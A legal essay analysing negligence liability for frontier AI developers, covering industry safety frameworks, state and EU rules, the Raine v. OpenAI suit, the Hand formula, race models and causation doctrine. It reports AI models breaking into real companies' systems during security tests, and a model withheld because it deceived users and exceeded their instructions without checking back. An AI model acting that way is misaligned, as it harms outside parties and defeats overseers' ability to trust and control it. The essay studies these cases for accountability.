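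A surgeon often has to operate on a patient who will die without treatment, whereas a developer can usually delay releasing a model to learn more about it. Waiting could therefore prevent some of the harm that even competent developers cause. The protection for minority schools would also work oddly in an industry with so few firms, because each company could call its own method a school of thought and find experts among its current and former staff. Experts already explain industry practice to juries in negligence cases, so the testimony Choi hopes for is available under the ordinary standard too.

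### What frontier developers do

If courts give AI developers' customs no special deference, those customs are evidence like any other, and their weight depends on what the industry does. The most visible common practice is the safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Most of the policies cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they commit the company to test for those capabilities and strengthen its safeguards if it finds them. A company that released a highly capable model with no framework would now depart from a fairly well-defined custom.

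The resemblance is weaker in the details. Companies set their thresholds in different places, and some reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival does not match them. Their grades also differ in the December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba got a D-. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a firm that tests carefully but publishes nothing will look worse than it is.

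The July 2025 edition found that only three of the seven companies it covered (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. Someone injured through another company's untested model could point to those three as proof that the tests are feasible. These three leading developers make up a large part of a small industry, so the plaintiff could show more than the practice of a single careful firm, which is not enough under *Trimarco*.

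A plaintiff suing one of the three leaders would have a harder case, because she could not easily show that it did less than its rivals. She might turn to the index's category for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people and in which no company scored above a D in either edition. Those grades might reflect the kind of lagging industry Hand described, but a low grade does not identify an available precaution that would have prevented her injury.

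Legislatures have begun to turn parts of this practice into law. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

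| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Published July 2025; the Commission could enforce the underlying duties from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Write it, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Outside testing | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Describe the use of outsiders | Required before release, with exceptions |
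| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Neither state law sets a maximum level of risk for a model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule. A company can therefore comply with both statutes by publishing a weak framework and following it. Outside testing is the clearest difference between the American and European rules, and an American plaintiff could cite the European requirement to show that such testing is practical.

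A breach of one of these laws would not automatically prove negligence. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 New York case about a man who treated a patient without a medical licence. The court held that the missing licence did not prove careless treatment unless the two were logically connected. By the same reasoning, filing a transparency report late does not show that a developer built its model carelessly. Skipping a test that the developer promised in its framework is different, because the test might have revealed the danger. In the invented case, if Lab A had promised the $300 million safeguard in its framework, it would have trouble arguing that the safeguard was unreasonable to expect.

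### Whether practice already falls below recognised standards

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many developers are already breaching a duty of care. It starts from NIST's framework and its 2024 supplement on generative AI, which suggests that companies devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. In 2023, leading companies had also promised the White House that they would adopt shared safety standards, citing NIST's framework as an example. The paper concludes that having a halting plan is the accepted standard, and that the many companies that appeared to have none were in breach unless they had unpublished plans.

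The argument is useful because it separates an industry's standards from its practices. If an industry agrees in writing that a precaution is sensible and then fails to take it, the written agreement is evidence against the industry. But the conclusion goes too far. NIST's guidance is voluntary and meant to be adapted to each company's needs, so departing from one suggestion is at most evidence of carelessness. The paper's evidence that companies lacked plans dates from 2024, and several have since published frameworks with conditions for stopping. The paper also says that a company without a plan would be liable for any damage that resulted from not having one. A plaintiff would still have to show that the company would have used the plan and that using it would have prevented her injury.

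The survey by Hurwitz and Lu gives a better idea of how courts treat documents like NIST's. They searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near words about liability, reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 decisions. They warn that the dataset is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical analysis. Reported decisions also leave out most settlements and many jury verdicts, so the survey cannot show how often following a standard helps a defendant win.

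Another weakness in the method is that the researchers used ChatGPT to look for further patterns in their case summaries and outlines, and to draft the parts of the article on the survey and on AI. They revised the draft, but one footnote still merges two of the surveyed cases, from different courts, under a name that belongs to neither. The article's broad findings fit settled doctrine and are more reliable than its individual citations.

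The survey found nothing like the deference that doctors receive. Courts usually treated standards as material for expert witnesses, and many disputes were about whether an expert had chosen the right standard and applied it properly. Similarly, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, the judge let Tesla use an engineering society's scale of driving automation to argue that a human driver had to supervise the car. In 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

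The date of a standard also matters, especially in an industry that changes as fast as AI. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. A plaintiff could use a safeguard from 2026 to show what a developer could have built in 2024, though she would need other evidence that the developer should have known to build it.

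Following a standard can still help a defendant. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts have generally refused to award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, against companies that complied with industry standards. Legislatures can go further and make compliance a full defence, as Michigan did for drugs approved by the federal Food and Drug Administration. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives AI developers such a defence.

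### State-of-the-art testing in Raine v. OpenAI

The suit over Adam Raine's death shows how a dispute about AI custom may look in court. OpenAI has defended its testing of GPT-4o as state of the art. Lawyers use that phrase for evidence of what an industry knew and expected at the time, so the defence invites a comparison with other developers. It is also a stronger claim than compliance with custom, and a company that describes its testing as the best available cannot easily argue that everybody's testing was equally limited.

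OpenAI has facts to support the description. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries tried to elicit harmful behavior from GPT-4o before its launch, with access to successive versions over several months. This seems inconsistent with the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluation into one week to beat Google. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate suit, repeats that allegation and also alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled his safety team. Both accounts could be true if outsiders tested early versions for months and the evaluation of the finished model took a week.

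The kind of testing may matter more than its length. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Raine's parents allege that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single, isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. In August 2025, on the day the parents first sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". If other developers also relied on single prompts in 2024, OpenAI could call that the custom. The plaintiffs could reply, as Hand did, that the whole industry had lagged, and that testing long conversations was an obvious precaution for a product built to hold them. The 2025 statement does not prove what OpenAI knew when it launched the model in May 2024. But Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death in April 2025, so what OpenAI learned after the launch is also relevant.

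The complaint also compares OpenAI's guidelines with its earlier ones. From 2022, the guidelines instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content promoting self-harm. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced them with guidelines that instructed the model to let distressed users feel heard and not to end the conversation. A company's past use of a precaution is good evidence that the precaution was feasible, but it doesn't show that dropping it was careless. The new guidelines also instructed the model to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources, and a flat refusal might leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. A jury would have to decide whether the change increased the risk.

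OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported its claim that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. OpenAI also says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it has given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI could win on causation without any ruling on its testing.

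Such a ruling may take a long time. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve wrongful death suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation was still under way on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Settlements could delay a ruling further. The parties to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could address the standard of care.

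### The security-test incidents of 2026

The companies' ordinary testing is in dispute in Raine's case, and the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems in four cases while it was testing their cybersecurity skills. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI had a similar escape, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

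A developer sued over such an incident would have weak evidence of a custom if it pointed to similar accidents at its most careful rivals. Anthropic meant to keep its tests away from real systems and failed, much as the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* carried radios that did not work. If other developers also meant to isolate their tests, isolation was the custom and the accidents were departures from it. The developer would do better to argue that it took the usual steps to isolate the test and made a mistake that a careful engineer could make.

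That argument became harder to make once the first disclosures were public. Before then, a developer could say it had not expected a model to treat a real company's network as part of an exercise. Afterwards, every developer knew this could happen, and checking whether a test is connected to the internet is a very small burden compared with the harm a capable model could do. The victims were companies that had no part in the tests, so they could not have bargained with the developers over the level of care.

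Regulators have not yet decided the consequences. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. Even if they are right, the exemption would not decide a negligence claim by a company whose systems a model had entered.

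## Whether losing ground to rivals counts as a cost of care

A developer that cannot rely on custom can still argue that more care would have cost too much. Negligence law does not require anyone to spend more on a precaution than it is worth. A developer making the competitive-cost claim wants the court to count customers lost to a rival as part of the cost of care.

### The Hand formula and Lab A

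Learned Hand set out the usual test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and nobody on board. Men from a tug moving nearby barges adjusted her lines, which then gave way, and she drifted into a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save her, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee, the attendant responsible for her, had left twenty-one hours before she broke loose. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for the sinking.

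Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the severity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. He held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, which left the owner bearing a third of the loss from the sinking.

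Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a court should compare a precaution's burden with the expected harm it would avoid. Lab A's safeguard cuts the chance of a $200 billion harm from 1% to 0.4%, which reduces the expected harm by $1.2 billion. The burden depends on which of the costs the court counts.

| What the court counts | Burden | Is leaving out the safeguard negligent? |
|---|---|---|
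| Lab A's outlay | $300 million | Yes |
| Lab A's outlay and its users' loss from the delay | $400 million | Yes |
| Lab A's outlay and the profit that moves to Lab B | $1.3 billion | No |
| All three | $1.4 billion | No |

The outcome therefore depends on whether the $1 billion in profit counts as a cost. In a real trial, the figures would be much less certain. If the safeguard cut the risk by 0.8 points instead of 0.6, it would avoid $1.6 billion of expected harm, and Lab A would lose even with every cost counted. Hand wrote in 1949 that statistics for estimating the probability of an accident are never available. A developer that relies on a close calculation therefore depends mostly on its own estimates of the risk and of the sales it would have lost.

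### Whose costs count

Most authorities describe the burden in a way that favours Lab A. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, found that nearly all American courts and scholars who have used the formula look at the cost to the defendant. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), where a driver had cut a curve before a bridge, Hand weighed the danger to others against "the interest which he must sacrifice to avoid the risk", which for Lab A would include its profit.

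Perry argues that courts should instead count a precaution's foreseeable costs to everyone. In his example, a bus driver takes medical staff to a hospital at fifty miles an hour. Slowing to thirty would reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500 and cost the driver $50, perhaps because he is paid by the ride. But it would also delay medical care, at a loss of about $480. The full cost is about $530, so slowing down would do more harm than good, even though a court that counted only the driver's $50 would require it. On Perry's view, the $100 million that Lab A's users lose belongs in the burden.

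The same reasoning is a problem for Lab A's claim about profit. If the driver completes fewer rides and nobody replaces him, some passengers go without. If another driver takes those passengers at the same fare, the first driver loses what the second gains, and everyone still gets to the hospital. Economists call this a transfer. Lab A's $1 billion has likewise gone to Lab B, and the $100 million already includes the harm to customers from having to wait or switch. Counting everyone's costs therefore gives a burden of $400 million.

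Parts of the Third Restatement support each approach. Section 3 lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors, without specifying whose burden. An earlier draft, quoted in Gilles's *On Determining Negligence* (2001), referred to the burden on "the actor and others". That wider view survives in comment e, under which a court considers what the actor or others gain when the actor omits a precaution. But under comment d to section 6, it is wrong to impose a risk greater than the burden "the actor would bear" in avoiding it, which appears to count only the defendant's costs. Comment e is the better guide for Lab A because it explains how to do the balancing. A court that followed it and counted Lab A's $1 billion gain from skipping the safeguard would also have to count Lab B's $1 billion loss.

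One argument for counting Lab A's loss anyway is based on fairness. A negligence suit is between one plaintiff and one defendant, and Lab B's windfall does not compensate Lab A. If people are legally expected to value others' interests as highly as their own, they should be allowed to value their own just as highly. On this view, a defendant need not give up $1.3 billion to spare other people an expected loss of $1.2 billion, even if a rival ends up with the money.

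That argument treats the defendant's gain as interchangeable with danger to someone else. Perry replies that a person who exposes others to a substantial risk for personal gain, when he would not accept that risk himself, does not treat them as equals, even if prevention would cost more than the expected loss. Stein (2017), in *The Domain of Torts*, argues that courts already follow a similar principle. In his view, when the benefit of risky conduct is purely private, the defendant is liable for imposing a risk that the victim does not impose in return, however large the benefit. Courts weigh costs against benefits only when the public gains. Under this theory, Lab A could cite its model's usefulness to the public but not its own profit. Stein presents the theory as a correction to the conventional one, so a court that follows the usual wording of the Hand formula might not accept it.

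Lab A has a better argument about the long run. Profits pay for research, including safety research, and a company that keeps losing $1 billion at a time may have to break up a team that would be hard to rebuild. Those would be real losses to society. But a court should then count the research and expertise that the evidence shows would be lost, rather than the whole $1 billion. Lab B may also spend some of the money on research.

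Gilles points out that applying the formula requires a value judgement even when all the facts are known, because the facts alone don't determine how a jury should compare a $1,000 test with a 1% chance of losing a leg. He thinks juries should use the community's values. A jury applying those values might well sympathise with a small business that could not afford a precaution, but it would probably have less sympathy for a company that endangered strangers to keep its market share. The judge in *Murtaugh* had no sympathy for a similar plea made on behalf of the tug in 1880.

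### The Titanic inquiry

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report on the Loss of the "Titanic"* (1912) dealt with a dangerous practice that competition had probably produced. Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry, found that Captain Smith, who knew there was ice nearby, could have steered well to the south or slowed down considerably as night came on, but did neither.

Witnesses told Mersey that for a quarter of a century or more, liners on this route had likewise kept their course and speed near ice at night in clear weather, trusting to a sharp lookout, and that no casualties had resulted. Mersey accepted this evidence but concluded that the disaster had proved the practice bad. He wrote that its root was "probably to be found in competition" and in the public's desire for quick passages, rather than in the judgment of navigators. He called the captain's decision a very grievous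 mistake but did not find it negligent, because other skilled men would have done the same. He warned in the *Report* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that the same mistake "would without doubt be negligence in any similar case in the future".

Mersey excused the captain because of past practice and experience. He found that the captain was not trying to make a fast passage or to please the shipowner's chairman, who was on board. Mersey mentioned competition to explain how a bad practice had become normal, which is a reason to trust the practice less. His wording does not support the argument a developer might make, that the captain escaped blame for giving in to competitive pressure.

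The experience was also weaker evidence than it looked. At the hearing transcribed in *Day 31* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, the shipping line's lawyer argued that the practice was reasonable because such wrecks were rare. A union representative answered that there had been "heaps of collisions with icebergs", though not wrecks. Those collisions had already shown that a sharp lookout did not always work. Mersey's finding also did not bind the civil courts. In *Ryan v. Oceanic Steam Navigation Company*, a suit over the death of a third-class passenger, a London jury found in 1913 that the ship's speed had been negligent, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict.

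Mersey's approach excuses an industry until its first disaster. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry transcript records him saying that if the same thing happened tomorrow, he could scarcely imagine that it would not be negligence "of a very gross kind". That standard is lenient even for a shipwreck, and it would be hard to defend for a harm costing $200 billion. The Hand formula requires only that the risk be foreseeable, even if no disaster has happened yet, and frontier developers have for years been publishing lists of the harm their models might do.

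### Why careful companies still race

Competitive pressure can push even a conscientious company to leave out a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose that Lab B now has the same choice as Lab A, and that each lab values a dollar's reduction in the expected harm from its own model as much as a dollar of profit. Adding the safeguard costs a lab $300 million and reduces its expected harm by $1.2 billion. If only one lab adds it, that lab also loses $1 billion in profit to the other.

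| | Lab B adds the safeguard | Lab B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A adds the safeguard | Each gains $900 million | A loses $100 million, B gains $1 billion |
| Lab A releases now | A gains $1 billion, B loses $100 million | Neither gains anything |

Each lab is $100 million better off releasing now, whatever the other does. So both release and gain nothing, although each would have been $900 million better off if both had added the safeguard. This is a collective-action problem, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

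*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a general model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

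In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *es* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has only added ε to its own risk of disaster. The expected gain (*es*ε/μ) and the expected loss (ε/*n*) balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

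With μ and *e* both set to 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of one half, giving a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would each choose one fifth, raising the chance to 80%. If two teams cared only half as much about who won, they would choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. If the two teams in the first example knew each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

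The teams gain nothing if they all cut corners. In the simplest version of the model, they all choose the same level of safety, so each wins with probability 1/*n*, just as it would if all of them were careful. A rule that forced every team to be safe would leave their chances of winning unchanged.

Among other simplifications, the model has one race with one winner. AI companies release new systems every few months and can lose customers after an accident, which gives them a reason to be careful. But the teams in the model bear all the harm from a disaster, whereas most of the harm a real company causes may fall on strangers. A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (2020) by Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, also qualifies the case for imposing safety rules everywhere. It models a race in which companies that ignore safety win if the prize is close. Companies' interests conflicted with society's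 only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in some longer races society did better when companies took more risks. Negligence law avoids part of this problem because it requires only precautions that are worth their cost.

If courts applied the Hand formula to both labs without counting transferred profit, both would have to add the safeguard. Lab A's customers would then have no less careful rival to switch to, and most of its $1 billion loss would disappear. Together the labs would spend $600 million to avoid $2.4 billion of expected harm. Users might lose more if both models were late, but the safeguards would still be worthwhile unless that loss exceeded $1.8 billion. If courts instead accepted the competitive-cost claim, each lab could use the other's carelessness as its excuse, so the size of Lab A's loss depends partly on whether courts accept that claim.

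### Rivals that escape liability

This solution assumes that the courts can make Lab B pay for the harm it causes. Lab B might be too poor to pay, which lawyers call being judgment-proof, or it might be a foreign company with no assets that an American court could seize.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law still gives a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it caused some reason to be careful. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by taking reasonable care, which gives it some reason to choose the safer release.

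But the incentive shrinks with the developer's assets. In Ramakrishnan's other example, a developer worth $5 billion could spend $10 million on basic safety, leaving a 1% risk of a $200 billion harm, or $200 million on comprehensive safety, leaving a 0.1% risk. He thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the second. But by his figures, comprehensive safety costs $190 million more and would spare the developer at most a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million. Liability alone would therefore not justify the extra spending, though concern for its reputation might. Lawmakers could close some of this gap by requiring developers to carry insurance or to take specified precautions before release.

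If Lab B is abroad, the $1 billion leaves the country, and a judge who cared only about national wealth might call it a real loss. But a victim's claim would then depend on the nationality of the company that gained the defendant's customers. Steelmakers and shipowners have always had foreign competitors, and courts have not given them a lower standard of care for that reason. A treaty can deal with the competitive problem more directly. Two years after the *Titanic* sank, an international convention on safety at sea required the master of every ship near reported ice to slow down at night or change course. The rule applied to all the liners competing on the Atlantic, whatever their nationality. War kept the convention from taking full effect, but another in 1929 repeated the rule.

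These measures would take time, and until then a careful developer might still lose business to a company beyond the courts' reach. That would be unfair to the developer, but the safeguard would be worth just as much to the people it protects, unless the developer's restraint led the rival to cause more harm, which is the safer-builder claim.

### Whether reasonable care can mean not releasing a model

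Sometimes the only way to avoid a danger is to hold back the model. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that negligence law would require this. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, he writes, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver should have chosen a lighter car. He similarly expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he adds that if current science cannot predict or prevent a dangerous behaviour, a court has no reasonable precaution to point to, and he therefore favours strict liability.

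Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be a failure to take care. He accepts that few judges would let a jury punish a driver for taking a longer, prettier route to the grocery store, but he thinks this is because society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving. It does not similarly tolerate the release of dangerous AI systems. Jury instructions also don't distinguish between precautions and activities. California's define negligence as doing something a reasonably careful person would not do, or failing to do something such a person would do. He adds that a company would be inviting punitive damages if it told a jury it had no way to make its model safe.

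In *Bolton v. Stone*, Lord Reid said that courts should not consider the difficulty of taking precautions, and that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. The first remark would rule out the competitive-cost claim and most other arguments about cost. But the injured woman lost, because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years and the judges thought the risk too small. Both remarks are therefore dicta, and American courts that use the Hand formula do consider the difficulty of precautions.

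*Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) is better authority in the United States. It concerned a woman who died of a lung disease after taking a weight-loss drug. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum from giving a warning, through giving a stronger one, to taking the drug off the market. It held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone", a test that does not take the company's lost sales into account.

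Ramakrishnan has the stronger legal argument, since these cases show that negligence can cover a decision to sell. Weil may still be right about what will usually happen, because a plaintiff can more easily prove that a developer skipped a particular test than that nobody should have released the model. Under the Third Restatement, a court may also rule that there is no duty when the complaint is only that a company makes a certain kind of product. The test in *Lance* is hard to apply to AI, because a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use has no patients who benefit from it, whereas a general-purpose model can be useful to nearly all its users and still endanger strangers.

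For such a model, a jury would have to weigh the total public benefit of the release against the total risk. Even with the safeguard, Lab A's model carries a 0.4% chance of a $200 billion harm, an expected loss of $800 million. Releasing it would be unreasonable if the public gained less than that. The jury should count only the benefits that people could not get from other models, so competition weakens Lab A's case for release. If Lab B sells a model nearly as good, the public loses little when Lab A withholds its model.

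### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI, a leading developer, confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at working without human help.

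OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, while its rivals were releasing models, and it stayed in business. This is good evidence against any claim that competition makes it impossible for a frontier developer to stop. A plaintiff suing another developer could cite the decision to show that holding back a finished model is practical.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is less useful for estimating what restraint costs. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so its customers already had something new. It also had a commercial reason to withhold this model, because customers don't want one that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. It would have had much less reason to withhold a model that served its customers well and endangered only third parties.

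## Whether the harm would have happened anyway

A developer that failed to take reasonable care can still win if its carelessness made no difference to the victim. The inevitability claim is an argument of this kind. In public debate, it is usually the broad claim that dangerous systems are coming whoever builds them. In court, the judge and jury have to decide the narrower question of what would have happened to one particular plaintiff.

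### What the but-for test compares

Under the but-for test in Section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. It need not be the only cause. If a loss would not have occurred without both a criminal's decision to attack and a developer's failure to guard its model, both are factual causes. The plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, which courts often describe as a likelihood greater than fifty percent (Robertson, 2009). Earlier Restatements also let juries look for a "substantial factor", a vaguer idea that the Third Restatement dropped. Garmisa (2021) reported that the highest court in Massachusetts found the reasons for the change persuasive and now uses the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

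To apply the test, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken care. It keeps everything else the same, except where people would have reacted to the change. If Lab A is the defendant and Lab B had already released a dangerous model, the court treats that model as still available. Lab A may also argue that Lab B would have committed a new wrong in Lab A's place, but courts are reluctant to assume that.

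ICLR's *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group (a partnership)* (2011) summarises a case in which the English Court of Appeal rejected an argument of this kind. A general practitioner carelessly delayed sending a sick child to hospital, and the hospital then treated her inadequately. Her hip was permanently damaged, though she would probably have recovered fully with a prompt referral and proper treatment. The trial judge held that the doctor's delay had not caused the permanent injury, because the hospital would have failed her anyway. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Lord Neuberger presumed that the hospital would have treated her competently if she had arrived on time. He added that a doctor cannot escape liability by proving that the hospital would have been negligent too. According to Mackenzie's *clinical negligence*, one of the three judges dissented.

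American courts need not follow this decision, and a doctor who refers a patient relies on the hospital in a way that Lab A does not rely on Lab B. Still, it is good authority against a developer that argues the harm would have happened anyway because someone else would have been careless.

### Cases with more than one cause

People who claim that the harm was inevitable tend to conflate three situations that the law treats differently. Two causes may both produce the harm, one cause may produce it before the other can, or the victim may already be doomed when the defendant injures her.

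*Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway* (191 Wis. 610, 1927) is a leading case on harm with two causes, each sufficient on its own. Sparks from a locomotive started a fire north-east of the plaintiff's property, and another fire, of unknown origin, came from the north-west. The fires joined 940 feet from the property and destroyed it. Either fire would have done so alone, so on a strict but-for test neither caused the loss. Justice Owen nevertheless held the railway liable for all of it, because if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss.

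The railway also argued that nobody knew who had set the other fire. Owen answered that excusing the railway for that reason would favour the wrongdoer over its innocent victim. He accepted that the railway might have had a defence if lightning had started the other fire, or if that fire had been so much larger that it absorbed the railway's. But the railway would have had to prove one of these, and it had not tried.

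Section 27 of the Third Restatement now covers such cases. Several acts all count as factual causes if each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, traces the rule to *Anderson*, another railway fire case.

*The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* (Wright, 2003) proposes a more general test. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Wright applies this test to *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 case in which twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. No owner's sewage alone would have caused the stench, and removing one owner's share would not have cured it, but the court held that all of them had caused it. The same reasoning would apply if an attacker built a weapon using answers from several models and had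 more help than he needed.

The law is different when one cause acts before another can. In Wright's variation on *Kingston*, one fire burns the property down before the other arrives, so only the first is a cause. In an English case that Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Interactive key cases* summarises, two careless drivers hit the same wing of a car within several weeks. Only the first driver had to pay for a respray, because the first collision had already made it necessary. A developer's model that has done the damage is likewise the cause, even if a rival's model might have done the same damage later.

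The best authority for the claim that the harm was inevitable is *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co* (1932). Boys in New Hampshire used to climb on the girders of a bridge, close to the electric company's wires. One of them lost his balance, grabbed a wire to stop himself falling and died from the shock. Justice Allen held that the boy's probable future without the current affected both liability and damages. If he would probably have fallen to his death, the company owed nothing except for any conscious suffering from the shock. If the fall would have crippled him, the company had to pay only for the life and earnings he would have had after that injury. A jury still had to hear the case, because he might have recovered his balance.

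The boy in *Dillon* was already falling when he touched the wire, and no other wrongdoer had pushed him. Wright argues that a defendant who has caused harm should escape liability only by proving that the harm would almost certainly have happened without anyone's wrongful conduct. Allen seems to have required only that this be probable, so *Dillon* is more generous to defendants than Wright's test. But even *Dillon* is little help to a developer whose model injured someone who was not already in danger.

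### How the alternative affects damages

Courts face these problems again when they calculate damages. In 2023, members of the American Law Institute approved a section on multiple sufficient causes as part of a separate Restatement volume on remedies. *Damages* (Sebok, 2024) describes how an earlier draft treated four situations.

| | The other cause was somebody's wrong | The other cause was innocent |
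|---|---|---|
| Both causes operated at the same time | Both wrongdoers can be liable | The draft took no position |
| The other cause came later, but before trial, and would have produced the same loss | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole continuing loss | The first wrongdoer pays only for losses up to that point |

Sebok objects to the difference in the bottom row. In his example, a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player with a five-year contract worth $1 million a year. A year later, just before trial, a doctor commits malpractice that would have ended the player's career anyway. The cyclist owes $5 million. If a natural illness had struck the player instead, the cyclist would owe only $1 million. Sebok doesn't see why the cyclist should benefit from bad luck but not from another person's wrong.

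The *Tithe Case* of 1506, which Wright discusses, suggests a reason. Corn set aside for a parson lay in a field where another man's cattle were trespassing. The defendant moved it to the parson's barn to save it, and it perished there. The court held him liable despite his good intentions. If the cattle had eaten the corn, the parson could have claimed its value from their owner, but he could claim for the loss in the barn only from the defendant.

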